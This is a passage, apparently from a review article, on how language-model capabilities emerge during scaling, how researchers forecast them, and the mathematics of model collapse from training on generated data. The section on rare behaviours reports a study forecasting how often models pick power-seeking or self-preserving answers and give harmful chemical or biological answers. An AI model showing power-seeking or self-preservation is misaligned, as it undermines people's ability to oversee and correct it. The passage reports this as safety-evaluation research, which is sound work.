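The first induction heads probably formed too early in training to have caused the jumps of 2022, even if in-context learning lies behind many of those jumps, as Lu and colleagues argue. LaMDA's 29- and 137-billion-parameter versions, for example, each trained on more than 100 billion tokens. If their induction heads formed at roughly the same point as in the smaller models, both versions had them long before training ended. A later change is a more likely cause, since Barez and colleagues report that some induction heads develop into another type of head that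 contributes most to few-shot performance.

### Repeating the same training run

Most scaling graphs show one training run for each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of models of each size, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

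At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed at them. Averaging the scores obscures this split. If 30 runs out of 100 score 95% and the other 70 score 5%, the average is 32%, which is far from any run's score. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score both rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained one model of each size could get a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the random seeds. Some of the jumps in the 2022 graphs could be due to this kind of luck, but checking would require training those models many more times.

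The experiments also found a real threshold, at a smaller size than most single runs would suggest. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Models may therefore be able to learn a task at a much smaller size than the one at which they usually learn it. In a similar test on counting, every one-layer model, however wide, failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on, despite counting almost perfectly at the trained lengths.

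Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups by scoring each answer on the loss of its worst token, and the groups remained. They used the worst token because errors were rare and an average over the whole answer would have hidden them.

Training a large model hundreds of times costs too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, using 80 different seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. When 10% of the text was exam questions, runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around chance or better. A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model isn't giving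 valid answers, so the experiment mostly tests whether models learn the answer format and is weaker evidence about the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

In one grammar experiment, researchers trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", most six-layer models correctly produced "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and scored 100% on such sentences. Others learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, so depending on its random seed, a larger model could do much worse than a smaller one.

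### Sudden changes inside a smooth total

Sudden changes can also go unnoticed within a single run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that models make many abrupt gains during training, at different times for different skills, and that adding them together produces a smooth loss curve. Their method, POLCA, looks for these gains without a list of skills to test. It first follows the loss on each training example separately, then divides each change in that loss among directions in which the weights can move:

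change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss × distance moved)

A further term corrects for the curvature of the loss. The researchers then group examples whose loss falls at similar times because of movement in the same direction, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill.

The researchers tested POLCA on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by loss alone separated the digit positions in the answer. Grouping them by direction also revealed when the model learned to carry, which the loss curves had not shown. The researchers also report groups in English text that match recognisable skills. They define a breakthrough as the moment when the change in loss accelerates most. This definition is the weak point, because even a gentle curve has such a moment. It can date a change but cannot establish that the change was sudden.

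The quantisation model of scaling, which Barez and colleagues credit to Michaud and colleagues, is one theory of why loss can fall smoothly while skills appear suddenly. It assumes that a model learns many separate skills, each of which can appear abruptly, and that some are needed far more often than others. In a made-up example, the model learns the most common skills first, and the nth skill reduces loss by 1/n². After n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is roughly 1/n, so doubling the number of skills roughly halves it, which is a smooth scaling law. But a model can't do a task that needs the 5th, 12th and 20th skills until it has learned the 20th, so its success on that task can appear suddenly.

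| Skills learned | Avoidable loss left | Needed skills learned | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 1 of 3 | 0% |
| 19 | 0.051 | 2 of 3 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.049 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 3 of 3 | 100% |

If the model can only guess until it has all three skills, giving partial credit for the answer will not smooth out this jump. A forecaster could still predict the jump if they knew which skills the task needs and when the model will learn each one, but nobody has that information for a real benchmark.

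Du and colleagues' results don't fit the simplest version of this theory very well. Models should start to beat chance at different losses on tasks that need different skills, but they did so at a loss of about 2.2 on both professional exams and mathematics problems. Either both kinds of task depend on a shared skill that nobody has identified, or the match is a coincidence.

### From small models to frontier models

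Du and colleagues' largest model took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train by the usual estimate, close to the totals for the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models. That scale makes it a reasonable test of the claims made in 2022, but developers now train much larger models and post-train them extensively. Du and colleagues acknowledge that instruction tuning can improve scores on MMLU and GSM8K, so pre-training loss is a less reliable guide to a finished assistant. They also warn that larger models will not necessarily reach new thresholds.

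The details of grokking are unlikely to carry over to language models. Nanda and colleagues' network saw fewer than 4,000 examples thousands of times each, whereas 93% of the documents in Du and colleagues' training text appeared only once. A model trained on such text can hardly memorise everything first and discard what it memorised later. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking apply to large-scale pre-training.

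Differences between seeds may also matter less in ordinary language models. Van der Wal and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, repeated pre-training with different seeds and found that capabilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. In Zhao, Qin and colleagues' experiments, the sharpest splits between seeds came on narrow tasks where a model could fit the training data without learning the general rule. Varied pre-training text probably makes it harder for a model to do this, but developers are unlikely to test that by training a frontier model 200 times.

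There is better evidence for induction heads in larger models than for the other mechanisms. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested the 1,024 attention heads of Meta's Llama-3-8B on random sequences with repeated tokens. It scored each head from 0 to 1 by how much of its attention went to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. Because the study tested a finished model, it does not show whether these heads formed as suddenly as those in the smaller models.

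## Forecasts of capabilities made before the model existed

A forecast recorded before training is a much harder test of whether capabilities are foreseeable than a smooth curve found afterwards, because nobody can choose the task or the metric to suit the result. Such forecasts are rare. Most researchers test a forecasting method by hiding the results of larger existing models and predicting them from smaller ones. This is weaker evidence, because they can adjust the method until it works, but it gives some idea of how far ahead the method can predict and how large its errors are.

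### Extrapolating from smaller models

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

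The pass rate is the chance that a model's attempt at a problem passes the tests. OpenAI assumed that

average of −log(pass rate) = α · C⁻ᵏ

where C is compute and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. In a made-up example, the average falls from 4 to 2 when compute grows a thousandfold. Another thousandfold increase brings it to 1, and the typical pass rate goes from 2% to 14% to 37%.

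OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast for GPT-4 because its formula needs pass rates from several small models, which almost never solved those problems. But a sudden new ability would be most likely to appear on them. OpenAI divided the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty and plotted the result for one group. It said its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Berti and colleagues object that OpenAI did not disclose its methodology.

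On a task called Hindsight Neglect, even the direction of the trend was misleading. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed this trend. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50 is a bad one, even if the gambler wins. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, good bets win and bad bets lose in all the prompt's solved examples, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome.

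Some failed extrapolations may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the scaling law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, small errors compound over a long extrapolation, and forecasters still have to convert predicted loss into predicted task scores.

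### Early signs in weaker models

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such success rates by generating answers to a question until one or two were right, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first right answer came on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate was 0.005%.

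Researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on code mixed with general text, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast by fitting a curve to the average score on each test, and another by fitting a curve for each question, also using the loss on the right answers.

| Test (training data) | Actual success rate | Error when fitting each question | Error when fitting the average |
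|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 0.05% | 9% |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.28% | 3% | 21% |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.35% | 2% | 9% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.26% | 19% | 9% |

The errors are percentages of the actual rate. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05% error, but it is the best of four results, and the simpler method did better on Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, because the largest model took about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses obscure rare real successes.

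On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from the prompt, success rates grew faster and faster relative to the formula, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, requiring several reasoning steps would have the opposite effect, because the hardest step increasingly limits the model's success. They suggest instead that the network contains competing mechanisms, and that one that improves quickly with size eventually overtakes one that was better at first. A forecaster who has seen only the first mechanism at work can't allow for the second. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

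Fine-tuning can also reveal a capability early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model had made almost no progress beyond trivial scores by the end of its training, while the larger two had. The forecast had four steps:

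1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of the smallest model on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount of data D, find the pre-training loss E at which scores start to rise. More data moves this point towards weaker models.
3. Fit the formula E(D) = k · (log D)ᵃ + c, where k, a and c are constants.
4. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

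All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it succeeded using models with about a quarter of the necessary compute, while the other two benchmarks required models with about half. One of the GSM8K forecasts failed even though an earlier one had succeeded.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear when loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (plausibly 250 to 500 billion). By that estimate, an error of 0.1 in loss means being wrong about the necessary model size by a factor of nearly three. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not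 trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

Signs inside a network can warn that a capability will appear later in the same training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when each formed the earlier-layer attention head that induction heads depend on. The runs acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they had formed this head. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run, compared with 50 steps for a rule based on training loss. Howe also built an artificial language in which the early head was useful in itself. The head formed in all ten runs that could not acquire the capability, producing ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism produced none. Howe fixed the predictions before the data existed, which most work on internal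 signs does not do. However, the method requires knowing the mechanism in advance, and nobody knows the mechanism behind most capabilities that people worry about.

### Fitting across public models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models because training a new series is expensive. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation. The most important, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more ability from the same compute than others. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to the score on a harder task.

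Ruan and colleagues report that models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were enough to predict several supposedly emergent abilities, and that models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's scores as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks in several steps. However, they could make the GPT-4 prediction only because GPT-4 already existed. OpenAI had not published its training compute, so they had to place it on the curve by its scores on simpler benchmarks. To forecast a future model, they would need to know its compute and how efficiently its developer will use it. They recorded their fitted curves so that others could test them on later models.

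Post-training makes capabilities harder to forecast, because two models with similar pre-training compute can have very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates a boundary near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute. This is probably more useful for safety planning than an average, since a single unusually capable model can cause harm.

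### Why many scores resist prediction

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved along a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, or were too noisy or flat to give a usable trend. The 39% is the share of tasks that fit a simple formula when all the results are known. It is not the share of forecasts that come true, because a task can fit well and still depart from the curve in a larger model.

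The proportion also depends on how researchers run the test. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, showed an irregular trend in one study and a clean trend in another that used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer options. On CoQA, a reading test, the training text that seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on program code. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a trend in their own setting, but accept that better methods may remove some of the irregularity.

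Multiple-choice scores pose a separate forecasting problem because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how these scores are calculated for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The model first assigns a probability to the right answer among everything it could write, and the scoring software then compares that probability with those of the wrong options to decide whether to award the point.

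The probability a model assigns to the right answer on a multiple-choice question is not enough to predict its score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong answers. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the point when three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not when one of them has 0.6. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share of questions with such a strong correlation to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong reduced it further.

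The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A smoother metric is therefore not always more predictable, which qualifies the mirage argument from an earlier paper also led by Schaeffer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. That would be difficult, because the total probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

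### Steady averages and sudden gains in 2025 and 2026

Progress at the frontier has been fairly predictable on average. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data to December 2025 to estimate that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model of September 2026 should have scored about 166. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. An extrapolation made in early 2024 would have been much less accurate, because the best score then began to rise about 90% faster.

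Some individual scores have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% when it released the benchmark in March 2026. On the foundation's standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. In hindsight even this rise looks orderly, because progress on the kind of S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used was about equally fast from March to July and from July to September. But in March forecasters had only scores near zero, from which they could not tell how steep the curve would be.

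People's forecasts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported cybersecurity results above the earlier trend.

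All of this is consistent with the steady index, because an average over many skills can rise smoothly while each skill improves in a burst, as happened within single training runs. A forecast of the average is useful for planning budgets, but a safety team can't use it to predict which dangerous skill models will gain next.

### Surprises that come from the test

A model can score unexpectedly high even if its abilities were predicted correctly, because the score also depends on how the model is tested. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, and its score rose from 63% to 99.9%. A forecast of 63% would have been correct for the first set-up but far too low for the second.

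Earlier tests may also have been too weak to show what models could do. Hu and colleagues gave four small open models 10,000 attempts at each question in two BIG-bench tasks, and the models got most of the questions right at least once, though some of those answers were probably lucky. A better prompt can also draw out correct answers, for example by asking the model to work through a problem in steps. Ruan and colleagues predicted how much this technique would help stronger models from its effect on weaker ones, so at least some gains from prompting can be forecast.

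Testing the old model with the new prompts and tools can separate these causes. Suppose an old model scored 10% in last year's test and a new one scores 70% with better tools. If the old model scores 60% with those tools, most of the gain came from the tools, and last year's test was too weak. If it still scores 10%, the gain came from the new model, perhaps because only it can use the tools well. Developers can run this comparison only if they keep the old model available.

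### Behaviours too rare to appear in testing

A test can also miss a behaviour because it uses too few queries. If a model does something harmful once in a million queries, 10,000 test queries have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. In 100 million uses, it will happen about 100 times. A developer would need about three million test queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In this example, the model is the same before and after release, and the behaviour appears only because users send far more queries than the developer did in testing.

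In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict rare behaviours from small tests in which they had not yet occurred. Some queries are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, so the researchers estimated this probability for each query. They then used the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate to the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They assumed that −log p, where p is the highest probability, falls as a power of the number of queries.

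In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for p is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, however, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for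 a simpler method. Forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions were closer, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but a popular service handles billions a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, so a forecast based on last month's queries could be far too low.

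## The mathematics of training on a model's own output

Nobody can calculate exactly what happens when a large language model trains on its own text, so researchers study much simpler models, some with only two parameters, for which they can work out every step. The results explain why repeated training on generated data damages a model and what limits the damage, but the amounts of damage calculated apply only to the simple models.

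### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has two parameters: its mean, and its variance, which measures how spread out the values are. Suppose a researcher takes M values from a real population with variance σ² and repeats three steps:

1. Fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the M values most probable.
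2. Draw M new values from the fitted distribution.
3. Discard the old values and fit the new ones.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That distance is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the estimate tends to be slightly too low. On average it is (M − 1)/M of the variance of the distribution the values came from. After n rounds,

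expected variance = σ² · ((M − 1)/M)ⁿ

With M = 100, the variance falls by an average of 1% per round, so after 100 rounds the average across runs is about 37% of the original variance. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs end with a large variance.

Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. This keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of σ² after 100 rounds. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves it at 99% of where it started. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves that collapse is almost certain in such loops unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the researcher keeps the old data.

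The mean also moves, because the average of 100 random values differs slightly from the true mean, and the next round starts from that average. With maximum likelihood, the expected squared drift of the mean equals the expected loss of variance. After 100 rounds in the example, the fitted curve is much narrower than the real one, and its centre is typically about 0.8 of the real curve's standard deviations from the true mean.

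### How rare items vanish

A model can lose a rare fact in a single round of training. Suppose a model generates 1,000 documents, each with a 0.001 probability of mentioning a particular fact. The chance that none mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model learns probabilities by counting, it gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later model trained the same way can recover it.

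After ten rounds, the fact has disappeared in about 84% of runs. In the rest it is about six times as common as it was at the start, so its average probability over many runs is still 0.001. A fact that starts at 1% has almost no chance of vanishing in the first round but about an 18% chance of vanishing within ten. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that if nobody adds real data, such a loop ends with only one outcome left, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

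A real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability and can sometimes infer facts it never saw, so the loss is slower and less final. But a fact that would appear in only one in a billion generated documents is effectively lost unless someone generates billions of them.

### Three sources of error

Finite samples cause all the damage in these two examples. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov et al., 2023), which introduced the term model collapse, identified two other sources of error: limits on what the model can represent and imperfect training.

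A single bell curve can't represent a population whose values cluster around 0 and 10. The best fit has a mean of 5 and generates many values near 5 that the population doesn't contain, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Here, the model's limited form introduces error only in the first round, because a bell curve can fit the output of another bell curve perfectly.

Imperfect training can add error in every round. If a procedure always underestimates the variance by 1%, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds, even with unlimited data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that such biased estimates speed up collapse, and that the training set has to grow faster from round to round to prevent it.

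### Replacing the old data or keeping it

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, used it to compare replace training, in which each model trains only on the latest synthetic data, with accumulate training, in which it trains on all data so far. The first model learns its weights from N real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected squared error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

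E₁ = σ²d / (N − d − 1)

The model then generates N new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next model trains on those.

Under replace training, each model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new random error of the same size. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the error after n rounds is n · E₁.

Under accumulate training, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Each model's weights therefore equal the previous model's weights plus 1/n of a new error, which adds 1/n² to the squared error:

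Eₙ = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate rule, in which developers discard the real data but make the nth synthetic batch n times as large. The following figures are multiples of E₁.

| Rounds | Replace | Synthetic only, growing batch | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
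| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Models in the last two columns train on the same number of examples, so accumulation must help by keeping the old batches, not just by making the training set larger. Even if the real data is discarded, the error in this mathematical model stays bounded if the batches grow fast enough. If each batch is twice as large as the last, the error stays below about twice E₁.

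*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit of 1.64 beyond linear regression. It also cites an older result that an estimate from one round of synthetic data usually has twice the variance of one from the real data. This matches the factor of 2 for the second round of replace training.

Accumulate training takes more compute every round, so developers may prefer fixed-budget training, which uses a fixed-size sample of all data so far. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found that test loss worsened slowly under fixed-budget training. A possible explanation, based on the regression model, is that the pool of data changes slowly, as it does under accumulation, but every new model also has the full error from learning from a small sample. A rare fact missing from one round's sample can return in the next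 because it is still in the pool.

Developers can also add new human data. In the regression model, if a share r of each replaced batch is fresh real data, the error levels off at E₁ / (1 − (1 − r)²). That is 1.3 times E₁ with half real data, 5.3 times with 10% and about 50 times with 1%. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds that, in a simple statistical model of language, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, and developers who mix in real data still have to limit how much synthetic data they use.

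### When more data stops helping

Although the error stays bounded under accumulation, after 100 rounds the model has trained on 100 batches and does worse than the first model did with one. If all 100 batches had been real, its error would have been about 1% of E₁.

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of loss and treats collapse as a change in the scaling law. One cause is that generated text lacks the rare items, or tails, of human writing. Finite samples miss some of these, and the way developers generate text can remove many more. Top-p sampling, for example, picks only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.95, the toy customer-service program described earlier would never choose "deny the request", which has a probability of 0.019. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut that probability to 0.0008, and a second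 model trained on the output and sampled in the same way would choose it less than once in a million.

In the earlier example, a model learns the most common skills first and has an avoidable loss of about 1/n after learning n skills. If the synthetic text contains only the 1,000 most common skills, this loss falls normally at first and then levels off at about 0.001, however much of that text the developer adds. The plateau is hard to predict from models whose loss is still far above that level.

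Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove that a floor can appear even if only one example in 1,000 is synthetic. Their result concerns a single regression trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data. When there are many more examples than inputs,

error ≈ σ²d/N + p²c²

Here N is the total number of examples, p is now the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the real one. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't, because even with unlimited data the fitted rule ends up a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one.

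The floor can be very low. In a made-up case with ten inputs and σ² and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 0.1% gives a floor of one millionth, and the ordinary sampling error falls to that level only after ten million examples. With a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, and the sampling error reaches it after 1,000 examples. The 0.1% figure is an illustration rather than a threshold, since any fixed share above zero gives some floor, and the 2024 preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* used 1% instead. Giving the synthetic examples less weight works like reducing p, so it lowers the floor without removing it.

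The strong collapse result and the limit of 1.64 can both be true of the same model because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing from round to round, and under accumulation it stays below 1.64 times E₁. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keeps reducing the error, as more real data would. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the added data hasn't reduced the error, which is about 160 times what 100 real batches would have given. The two formulas also roughly agree on the level below which the error won't fall. By then 99% of the data is synthetic, and the models that produced it had errors of between one and 1.64 times E₁, so p²c² is also slightly more than E₁.

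### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Many of the papers stated no definition, and some used several. In the simple models above, the same training rule often leads to collapse under some definitions but not others.

| What counts as collapse | Replace | Accumulate |
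|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in error | Yes, after enough rounds | Probably not, as the rise is at most 64% |
| Any rise in error compared with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| Error that grows without limit | Yes | No |
| Variance that falls towards zero | Yes | No |
| A changed scaling law | Yes | Yes |
| Clusters of real data that vanish or merge | Yes, eventually | No, if the model learns by counting |
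| Rare real items that vanish | Yes | No, if the model learns by counting |
| Output unlike anything in the real data | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The finding that error grows without limit comes from the regression model. For the bell curve, the result depends on how the researcher estimates the variance from M samples. One common measure of error adds the squared difference between the fitted and original means to the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the researcher divides by M when estimating the variance, the expected value of this measure never exceeds 2σ². If the researcher divides by M − 1, it grows without limit because the fitted mean keeps drifting further from the original on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Shumailov's team proved the second result in a paper that defined collapse as lost tails and merged clusters, although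 neither causes the growing distance.

Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of models to generate pictures of faces, adding synthetic pictures to the real ones each time. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

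Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their data after every round. They are not neutral, since two of the four also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* But they consider the loss of rare data a real threat, and it could hurt people who need uncommon information from the model even if average error barely changes.

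### What selecting the data changes

All these results assume that synthetic data goes into training unchecked. Filtering the data with a verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, can make repeated training reduce errors instead of adding them. If the verifier accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by a/b. For example, if half of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, then 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If the next model learns to match that accuracy and the developer filters its output in the same way, the proportion rises to about 99%.

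The improvement depends on the verifier having information that the model lacks. If a model judges its own answers and has a misconception about the subject, it may accept that error as readily as a correct answer. Then a equals b for that error, and filtering leaves it as common as before.

Selection can also remove variety. If a filter rejects as odd every value more than one standard deviation from the mean of a bell curve, only 29% of the variance remains after one round, even with unlimited data. A filter for correctness can have a similar effect. If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at an easy problem and 1% at a hard one, keeping every correct answer gives 90 examples of the easy problem for each example of the hard one. Developers can avoid this by keeping the same number of answers to each problem, though they must then generate many more attempts at the hard ones.

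In the strong collapse formula, checking the data lowers c², and detecting and removing generated text lowers p. Hidden watermarks, which Xie and Hu list among the countermeasures, are one way to detect it. The type of generated text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that in one round of pre-training, rephrased web text was often helpful and textbook-style text was often harmful.

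### Several models that learn from one another

The web contains text from many companies' models, so a developer's model may train on competitors' output as well as its own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a diagram with an arrow from model A to model B whenever B trains on A's output. They divide a model's error by the error the same training method would produce on an equal amount of real data, and say the model collapses if this ratio grows without limit.

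Whether a model collapses depends on where its training data comes from. A stable source is either real data or a model that has stopped changing. A model collapses if it doesn't learn from any stable source, directly or through other models. Any model that learns from a collapsing model, directly or through others, also collapses, even if it also learns from a stable source. The remaining models do not collapse, including those that train only on synthetic data. A frozen model can serve as a stable source because its errors stay the same size.

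In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if 99% of the fourth model's data is real. In another example, four models train on the output of a frozen model, and none of them collapses. If the frozen model then starts to train on the output of one of the four, all five collapse, even though one of them also has real data.

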